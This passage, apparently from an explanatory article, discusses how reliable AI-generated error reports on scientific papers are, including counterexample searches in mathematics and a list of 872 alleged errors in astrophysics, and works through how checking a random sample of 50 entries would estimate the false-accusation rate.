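Using AI to find errors has worked better in mathematics, where one counterexample can prove that a theorem is false as stated. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) describes a study in which GPT-6.1 Sol searched for counterexamples to the main theorems of 656 recent papers. After a verification step, about 6% of the papers were classed as having a major error, meaning that a central claim needed reworking. Another 30% had an error that was simple to fix, and 28% had a gap in the literal wording, although the intended meaning was clear.

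Those categories separate a missing condition from a false main result. Counting every counterexample as a "major error" would have raised the share of papers with major errors from 6% to 64%. Handmer's first entry shows why a similar scale would help in astrophysics, where a claim can be too generous without being false.

The rate of major errors was only 1.5% (two of 137) for papers from August and September 2026. Many authors may have used AI to find and fix mistakes before posting their work. The article also suggests a less reassuring explanation, that models may be worse at detecting errors in arguments that AI helped to write.

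In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) reports using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five, including one of Castillo-Ramirez's own, and all five mistakes were real. This is encouraging, but with only five flags, the true share of flags that are correct could be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence.

### What the two designs can measure

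Because Bean's team knew the right answers in advance and had a control group, it could measure how often people were wrong and whether a chatbot helped them. Random assignment made it unlikely that the chatbot users did worse because they knew less about medicine. The study was less realistic than actual use, since nobody's health depended on the choice.

Handmer's list publicly accused named scientists of major errors, and specialists had to spend time checking whether the accusations were true. There was no answer key, and no comparison with what astrophysicists would have found in the same papers without AI.

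The entries Torrey examined were not a random sample either, because they concerned papers he already knew. Durrett's two examples both come from the top of the list, concern simulations and share an author. If both are wrong, at least two of the 872 entries are false, but the other 870 could be mostly right or mostly wrong.

### Checking a random 50

A random sample of 50 of the 872 entries would give an estimate of how many are false. Two specialists in the relevant field who had not worked on the paper or the list would separately judge whether each sampled entry described a major error, a minor one, a matter of judgement or no error.

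Suppose they find that 20 of the 50 entries describe no error. The estimated share of false entries is 20 ÷ 50 = 40%, or about 349 of the 872. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one random sample to another, is

√(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.069

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The interval runs from 26% to 54%, so between about 230 and 470 of the entries would be false. This range is wide, but it would rule out a list that is nearly all correct or nearly all wrong. Checking 200 entries would reduce the margin to about seven points.

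DeepFact's specialists needed about 25 minutes per claim. At that speed, two people could each check 50 entries in about 21 hours, although a difficult argument about a simulation might take much longer. That is a modest amount of work before accusing hundreds of scientists of error. If someone publishes the list unchecked and 349 entries are false, other people would need about 145 hours to refute them at the same speed.

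The sample would show how often the AI is wrong when it reports an error, but not how many errors it missed. To estimate the number missed, specialists would also have to read a random selection of the claims the AI checked and accepted.
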